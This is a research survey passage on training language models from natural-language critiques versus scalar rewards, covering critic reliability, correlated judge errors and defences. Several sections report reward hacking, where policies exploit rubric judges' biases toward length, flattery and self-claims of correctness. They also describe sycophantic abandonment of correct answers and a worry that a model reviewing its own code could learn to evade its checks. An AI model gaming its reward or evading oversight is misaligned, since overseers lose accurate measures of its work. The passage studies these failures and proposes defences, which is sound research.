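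The model learned what the words meant. On MATH500, it got 68.5% right when the requested critique was positive and 17.1% when it was negative. Because the model followed the critiques, praise for brevity made its answers shorter and shorter and training unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length. In a comparison, an older method that trains a model to write critiques, without rewards, reduced accuracy to 9.1%. Song and colleagues' success with predicting critiques may therefore depend on combining prediction with a reward.

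The paper says its method needs no verifier, conversion to scores or data filtering, but its experiments used scores in two places. For the first stage, the researchers dropped questions whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as favourable.

### Rewards for individual passages

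*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns critiques into numbers but preserves the location of each fault. GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a critique and lists the good and bad passages the critique refers to. A smaller model learns to do the same. During training, every token in a good passage gets +1, every token in a bad one gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then uses these numbers as rewards.

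| Test | PPO with one score per answer | Text2Grad | Text2Grad without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with human summaries) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Code, average of four tests | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

In the last column, GPT-4o marked the passages without first explaining its judgement, and Text2Grad scored below PPO on code and instructions. Marking faults is therefore not enough if the marks are unreliable, and the written explanation may help mainly by improving the marks.

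The conversion discards the direction of the advice. In one case, the critique was that a program had failed to check both ways of joining two strings. The policy received −1 for the faulty passage, which made that code less likely but did not specify the missing check. The equivalent in the coffee example is being told "the temperature is wrong" instead of "make it cooler". The policy still has to find the correction by trying alternatives.

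### Methods that combine critiques and rewards

Several methods use critiques to find better answers but still use rewards to update the model. Critique-GRPO, from *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trains on first attempts and critique-guided revisions, using a numerical reward. It builds on the observation that a model that has stopped improving under reinforcement learning can often fix its failed solutions after reading a critique. The paper reports average gains of 15.0 to 21.6 percentage points on Qwen models and 7.3 on Llama-3.2-3B. When the model critiqued its own answers, Critique-GRPO beat GRPO by 16.7 points on the competition test AIME 2024, or five of 30 problems.

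In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains when they ran Critique-GRPO on a one-billion-parameter model. They argue that a critique can be correct and still useless to the model that reads it, so their method, Bi-NAC, trains the critic too. One model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the first revises it. If the revision is correct, both models receive a reward of 1.

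They describe this as a bilevel problem, in which the critic anticipates how the answering model will adapt. Both models maximize the same average reward, though, so the bilevel version has the same best solution as ordinary joint training and changes only how training searches for it. In their tests on MATH-500, the bilevel version scored 46.6%, compared with 41.8% for joint training.

Singh and colleagues also measured how often rewards give a model nothing to learn from. They ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B with 200 programming problems, using groups of four answers per problem. They found that 83% of answers scored zero and 74% of groups produced no update. If all the problems had been equally hard, an 83% failure rate would have left only about 47% of groups without an update. The successes must have been concentrated on certain problems, so the model received almost no guidance on the others.

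Bi-NAC scored 46.6%, compared with 36.6% for GRPO and 39.6% with fixed feedback, but its score includes a critique and a revision at test time. The revision added 11.4 points, so first attempts were right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than with GRPO. Bi-NAC produces a better pair of models working together, which is useful, but these results don't show that critiques improved the policy when it works alone.

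Two other hybrids limit the role of rewards. *HDPO* (Ding, 2026) uses GRPO wherever it provides an update and self-distillation only on problems where every attempt failed. On those problems, the model sees the reference answer, writes new solutions and learns from the correct ones. This raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to help train a critic that predicts in words how an agent's action will turn out. The agent revises the action and learns from the revision, without using a reward in its own update.

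### When self-distillation makes a model worse

In 2026, several groups reported that self-distillation can damage a model's reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran SDPO on mathematics with a self-teacher that was given a full solution. GRPO raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%, but SDPO lowered it by about 40%.

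They trace the damage to expressions of doubt. Without help, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times. When it could see the solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times. Expressing doubt prompts a model to look for mistakes, which is useful only when it can't see the answer. If "wait" has a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.005 under the self-teacher, SDPO gives it an advantage of ln(0.005/0.1), or −3.0, even where the policy is about to make a mistake.

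Even ordinary supervised training on correct answers in this confident style hurt the model. Training on 800 of them lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on 800 correct answers written without help lowered it only to 51.0%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 50% to 30%, after fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning with expressions of doubt removed.

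Hübotter and colleagues had seen the same shortening as an advantage. In one chemistry example, GRPO's answer used "wait" 25 times and kept repeating itself, while SDPO's answer was correct and a seventh as long. Kim and colleagues suggest that brevity helps when training covers a narrow range of tasks, but hurts when it covers a wide range or when the model faces unfamiliar problems.

Their self-teacher read solutions, not critiques. The damage was smaller when they removed the reasoning from the solution and left only its final write-up. Since a critique usually reveals less than a solution, this suggests that a short critique would do less harm, but they didn't test one.

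The evidence on agents, which take many steps in an app or a code base, is mixed. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) tested OPSD, a close relative of SDPO whose self-teacher normally reads a reference solution. Training with OPSD made models of every size worse. Adding its loss to GRPO, even with a weight of 0.01, gave far worse results than GRPO alone. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is more favourable. It compared 16 kinds of extra information on three agent benchmarks and found that environment observations and strategies that address the model's mistakes often helped, but a correct solution alone was not enough. Models that reason at length benefited less consistently.

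In the first of these papers, the methods that avoided collapse used the reward and the feedback for different purposes. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes one of them, RLSD, as taking the direction of each update from the reward and its magnitude from self-distillation. If an answer passes, all its tokens become more likely, and if it fails, they all become less likely. The model also rereads the answer with extra information, which determines only how much each token's probability changes. This reverses the roles in the original proposal, where critiques were to provide the direction.

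*Le Critique* (2026) explains that matching a self-teacher is a different objective from maximizing reward, so it has a different best policy. The paper instead gives the extra information to a model that predicts the baseline, so the average update still follows the gradient of the expected reward J. But this approach can't use a critique of the finished answer, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on the answer.

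### Where a scalar remains

The final evaluation of all these methods uses scores, such as accuracy or a judge's rating. The table shows where the methods use scores before that.

| Method | What the critique does | Where a scalar enters training |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO on code | Changes the self-teacher's token probabilities | Not in the loss, but pass/fail results select the sample solutions |
| SDPO on science and tool use | No critique | Pass/fail results select the sample solutions |
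| RLTF, revised answers | Leads to a better answer | Update: the reward weights each revised answer |
| RLTF, predicted critiques | Provides text to predict | Update: a reward, alongside the prediction loss |
| Feedback-conditional policy (Luo and colleagues) | Labels the answer | Not in the loss, but correctness selects the first-stage data and scores select the favourable critiques |
| Text2Grad | Marks good and bad passages | Update: +1, 0 or −1 for each token |
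| Critique-GRPO | Leads to a better answer | Update: numerical reward |
| Bi-NAC | Leads to a better answer, also at test time | Update: pass/fail reward for both models |
| HDPO | No critique, only a reference answer | Update: GRPO's reward, and correctness selects the solutions to learn from |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | Leads to a better action | Update of the critic, not of the policy |

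SDPO and the feedback-conditional policy remove the reward from the loss but still use scores to choose what the model learns from. SDPO avoids scores in both the loss and this choice only on problems the model has not yet solved.

### Equal compute and equal information

A critique almost always contains more information than a score, so a method that uses critiques may beat GRPO only because it gets more information. The critic also uses compute, which comparisons often leave out. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) ask for tests with empty or random feedback, equal compute budgets, newer benchmarks, and models outside the Qwen family, since some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. They cite a measurement in which one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2. Hübotter and colleagues found a much smaller overhead for SDPO, but when they compare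 methods by the number of answers generated, they don't count the time spent rereading those answers.

No comparison among these methods meets all the conditions. Luo and colleagues come closest to giving both models equal information, because one model produced the critique and the score in a single response. The two kinds of feedback therefore also took the same compute to produce. But the critique-trained model had an extra stage of training on filtered data, and it tied with the score-trained model.

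Tests that remove the written feedback from an otherwise unchanged method give better evidence that critiques matter. Test output added 5.7 points to SDPO, and full critiques beat "correct" or "incorrect" in RLTF. In both cases the feedback also gave the learner more facts, such as the input that broke a program or what a much larger model had noticed about the answer. The tests therefore measure the value of the whole message, without separating its direction from its facts. They also don't show whether a developer would gain more by using the critic's compute for additional scored attempts.

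## Whether real critics meet the assumptions

The guarantees in earlier sections depend on properties of the feedback that researchers can measure.

| Condition in the theory | What to measure in a critic |
|---|---|
| Directions are right more than half the time | How many real faults it finds, and how many it invents |
| Errors are independent | How often several critics go wrong on the same item |
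| Errors average out | Whether mistakes lean one way, and whether training exploits them |
| Steps raise J | How many wrong answers a revision fixes, and how many right ones it breaks |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show that a critic meets the first condition. If 90% of answers are correct, a critic that approves every answer is right 90% of the time but never gives a direction.

### Critics with and without the rubric

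Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, measured how much different kinds of feedback help a model correct its work. The model has up to K attempts at each task and receives feedback after each failure. Seq@K is the share of tasks it solves. The usual measure, Pass@K, allows K independent attempts without feedback. They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks covering coding, complex instructions, medicine, research reports, and reasoning with specialist knowledge or unfamiliar rules. The models' weights stay fixed, so the test concerns revising answers, not training a policy. A pass/fail check determines when each run stops and also provides the final evaluation.

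The most informative comparison uses tasks that require specialist knowledge, with a rubric listing the requirements for a good answer. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first of five attempts missed and counted how many the best later attempt met. The results cover five models with 30 tasks each.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
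| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% |

On average, critiques written without the rubric helped no more than another independent attempt. They seemed to help Gemini 3 Flash, which repaired 42.0% of failed requirements with them and 30.8% without, but Opus 4.7 repaired only 26.0% with them, compared with 37.2% without. For two of the five models, critics gave instructions when they had the rubric and asked questions when they didn't, which could explain part of the difference the rubric made. For the other three, critics asked questions in both cases, and the rubric still raised the average repair rate from 39% to 72%.

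The critic learns the objective from the rubric. In one task, a strength coach for women had to refuse a request from a user on a men's netball team, and the rubric required the refusal to mention the user's gender explicitly. A critic that hasn't seen this requirement may give sensible advice that serves a different objective, which is a form of bias. The result is therefore better evidence of what critics need to know than of how well they reason. Using a rubric also requires someone to have already written down what a score would measure.

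Pass/fail feedback did help one strong model with coding. The table shows the share of problems solved within five attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Independent attempts | Pass/fail only | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

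Yen and colleagues think Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed once it knows the code failed. So a critique's value depends partly on what the learner could have inferred without it.

### Missed faults and invented ones

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test because experts can mark exactly where an argument fails. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models check 888 proofs written by other models, and compared the checkers' verdicts and explanations with those of experts.

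| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5's verdicts were right well over half the time, but for about a quarter of the flawed proofs it rejected, its explanation didn't match the experts'. A pass/fail reward would be correct in those cases, while a learner that followed the critique might rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place. Claude Opus 4.8 approved most of the flawed proofs. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

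A critic's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on human-graded competition proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checking made the models reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points.

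Asking a critic to check more thoroughly has a similar drawback. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) repeated each check and counted a step as wrong if any check flagged it. This catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms. For example, if a single check wrongly flags 10% of sound proofs, eight independent checks will together wrongly flag 57% of them.

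Critics of code face the same trade-off. Human trainers preferred the critiques of CriticGPT, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to those of ChatGPT in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer designed to raise fewer false alarms at the expense of missing some bugs. Programmers at the company change their code after 52.7% of its comments. That rate only roughly indicates accuracy, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

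Critics can be much less reliable in other fields. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the known defects in a set of engineering requirements over 100 runs, and half of them in its best run. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), a model's feedback on physics solutions was correct in 51 of 64 cases. Students rated the feedback's correctness 4.3 on average when it was correct and 4.0 when it was incorrect. The second average comes from only nine ratings, but the result suggests that a learner can't always filter out bad advice.

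Human critics may cover only a few attributes. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared people's and models' critiques of websites. A model that read the code raised about 15 issues per site, while the other sources, including people, raised two to four, though these counts don't show how many of the issues were real. People's written comments focused on search filters and the shopping cart, while the code critiques also covered forms and product pages.

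### Critics that make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine language models from seven families err independently, as majority voting requires. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes contain about as much information as

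k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Methods that weight the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap. By the same formula, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets. But human opinion also defined the right answers, so some of the models' shared errors may be differences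 of interpretation.

Correlated errors similarly limit how much averaging critiques can help. If the errors of n critiques have variance σ² and correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)φ)/n, which approaches φσ² rather than zero as n grows. At φ = 0.39, even an unlimited number of critics would reduce the typical error by only about 38%.

Other studies find highly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Choosing models from different companies may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different companies about as correlated as those from the same one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one model built specifically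 for making decisions, even when the language models were set to reason at length.

The problem is worse when the critic resembles the learner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and so overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own family. Self-critique is the extreme case because the critic and the learner are the same model. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model missing a fact can't discover this by rereading its own answer, and that a debate among similar models may only produce redundant agreement.

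### Bias that training exploits

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The bias includes preferences for long answers, flattery, and answers that include claims of their own correctness. A policy trained on the score can raise it by appealing to these preferences, which may be easier than improving the answer.

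In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a policy on medical and science questions. The reward came from a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied.

| Judge used in training | Medical: new credits that all three models rejected | Science: new credits that all three models rejected |
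|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, so the rubric itself was a biased measure of quality.

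The policy is gaming a scalar here, even though the scalar comes from written criteria. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the same pattern with ordinary reward models. In counselling and creative writing, the reward kept rising after performance on independent benchmarks started to fall.

There is less evidence about policies that learn from the text of critiques. The closest case is Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy, which gave shorter answers in response to praise for brevity. Removing the scalar from the loss therefore doesn't prevent a policy from learning to produce what its critic praises.

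A critic can also learn to exploit flaws in its own training reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a critic for matching human critiques. When the reward counted only how many human points the critic covered, it learned to list too many complaints. A reward that also took account of unmatched complaints worked at first, but with longer training the critic began repeating identical critiques, and its judgements got worse while its reward rose.

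*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests detecting gaming by grading the policy with a second, stronger judge during training. If the second judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, a constant bias in either judge can't be the cause, because it would shift that judge's scores by the same amount throughout. This test can still miss gaming if the two judges share a blind spot.

OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on model-written code and 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that oversight hasn't weakened meaningfully so far, but acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ in other ways.

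### What the learner does with a critique

A correct critique helps only if the learner uses it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organizing copies of one model on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the first, a reviewer sent advice to a separate solver. In the second, three copies discussed a shared draft and all had to approve it.

| Measure | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
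|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The group did better with less accurate critics because it acted on their advice. It also used about 50% more tokens, and the two arrangements differed in several other ways. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered its accuracy, while putting the advice directly into its working context helped somewhat.

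Yen and colleagues also found many ineffective revisions. A language model rated 44% of 842 revisions as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program 48% of the time. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models stopped improving before they reached their target accuracy, even when the critic had nearly complete access to the right answers.

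A better critic may not help if the learner can't carry out its advice. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced small critics with larger ones but kept the same reviser. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revised answers improved only slightly more than before. They then trained a critic using a score for whether it named a real weakness, whether the reviser followed its advice and whether the criticised aspect of the answer improved. This critic, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. The method updates the critic using the score, and the policy using comparisons between original and revised answers.

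Some learners have the opposite problem and give up correct answers too easily. *ReCrit* (2026) notes that changing an answer after criticism is useful when the answer was wrong and sycophantic when it was right. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" made it abandon four of 20 correct answers, while critiques of its reasoning did so much less often. Models also differ in how well they resist a useless critic. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) gave models the same verdict after every attempt, right or wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 2.5% for GPT-5 mini and up to 12.8% for o4-mini.

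### Whether revisions raise the objective

Suppose a share w of answers is wrong, and that a round of critiques fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

wf − (1 − w)b

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) provides values for f and b. Several models looked for faults in solutions to reasoning problems, and the solver tried again whenever they reported a qualifying fault. With detailed feedback, the solver corrected 181 of 372 flagged wrong answers (48.7%) and made 18 of 505 flagged right answers wrong (3.6%). With only the location of each fault, the rates were 39.2% and 5.3%. At the rates for detailed feedback, revising flagged answers raises accuracy if more than 7% of them are wrong.

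In the Seq@K tests, the learner received feedback only after a verdict that its answer was wrong, so it was never told to change a right one. A critic that works without a verdict also has to recognize when nothing needs changing. Even when an answer has failed, revising it can break a part that worked. Over four revisions of a podcast review, GPT-5.2 reduced the number of failed requirements from four to one, but the last revision fixed one requirement and broke another.

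Rising scores don't show that critiques point towards improvements if a system also selects the best results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own code. A model reads the log of a failed task, usually one picked at random, and proposes an improvement, but the system also favours high-scoring agents as starting points for further changes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examined 145 of these changes. The revised agent solved the task that had prompted the change in 8.3% of cases, compared with an average of 11.6% for the other tasks the previous version had failed. The proposals were meant to be general, so they could have helped without favouring that task. But on one coding benchmark, a typical change fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

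The system's best score on that benchmark still reached 0.50. In a simulation where changes had no effect on average, selection alone produced a median best score of 0.51. Without selection by score, the real system improved only from 0.20 to 0.233.

A controlled experiment in the same paper produced results more favorable to critiques. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to fix a failure when it received feedback on that failure than when it received feedback on another failure of the same kind. The effect for Phi-4-mini was 7 points and not statistically significant.

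### Defences against bad critiques

Several defences bring critics closer to the theory's conditions.

| Defence | Measured effect | Condition it helps to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Give the critic the rubric | Repaired requirements rise from 36.8% to 73.8% | Advice points towards the true objective |
| Report execution results | Sonnet 4.6 solves 97.5% of HumanEval Pro, up from 61.7% with pass/fail feedback | Directions are right more than half the time |
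| Combine different checks | Proof judges' balanced accuracy rises by up to 9.1 points | Errors are closer to independent |
| Use a stronger judge in training | Wrongly credited medical gains stay at 15–21% instead of rising from 39% to 65% | Less bias for the policy to exploit |
| Check each revision before accepting it | Mixed | Accepted steps don't lower J |

Execution results come from running the code, so the model's blind spots don't affect them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could read and run the whole codebase caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. The learner still has to interpret the output, and Tayal and colleagues warn that the learner may attribute an accurate error message to the wrong cause.

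Naik and colleagues improved proof judging by running a general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, then accepting a proof if at least eight of the 12 checks passed. Kohli's panels gained little from extra judges, probably because all the judges did the same task in the same way, whereas the specialized prompts check for different kinds of error, such as a misused theorem or a gap between two steps. Naik and colleagues chose the prompts and the threshold by their accuracy on graded proofs, so building this critic required scores.

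Kong and colleagues' own verifier accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. This catches errors that only some checks detect, but it also rejects more valid proofs. Barkallah and colleagues divide a proof into short blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check them separately. On long research papers, this method found more of the known errors and raised fewer false alarms than checking the whole text.

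*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing biased rubrics before training. Rubric Dropout hides some criteria at random at each step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same list.

The most direct way to prevent harmful revisions is to check each one against the current best version. *ReLook* (2025), a system that writes web pages, found that a page could get worse even after good suggestions. When revisions that lowered the score were penalized, the agent learned to revise less often. *ReLook* then accepted a revision only if it scored higher than every earlier version, which stabilized training. In Rong He's experiments, rejecting revisions that broke working answers helped only in some settings. Such a check depends on the quality of its judge, and it reintroduces a score or comparison for choosing among candidates.
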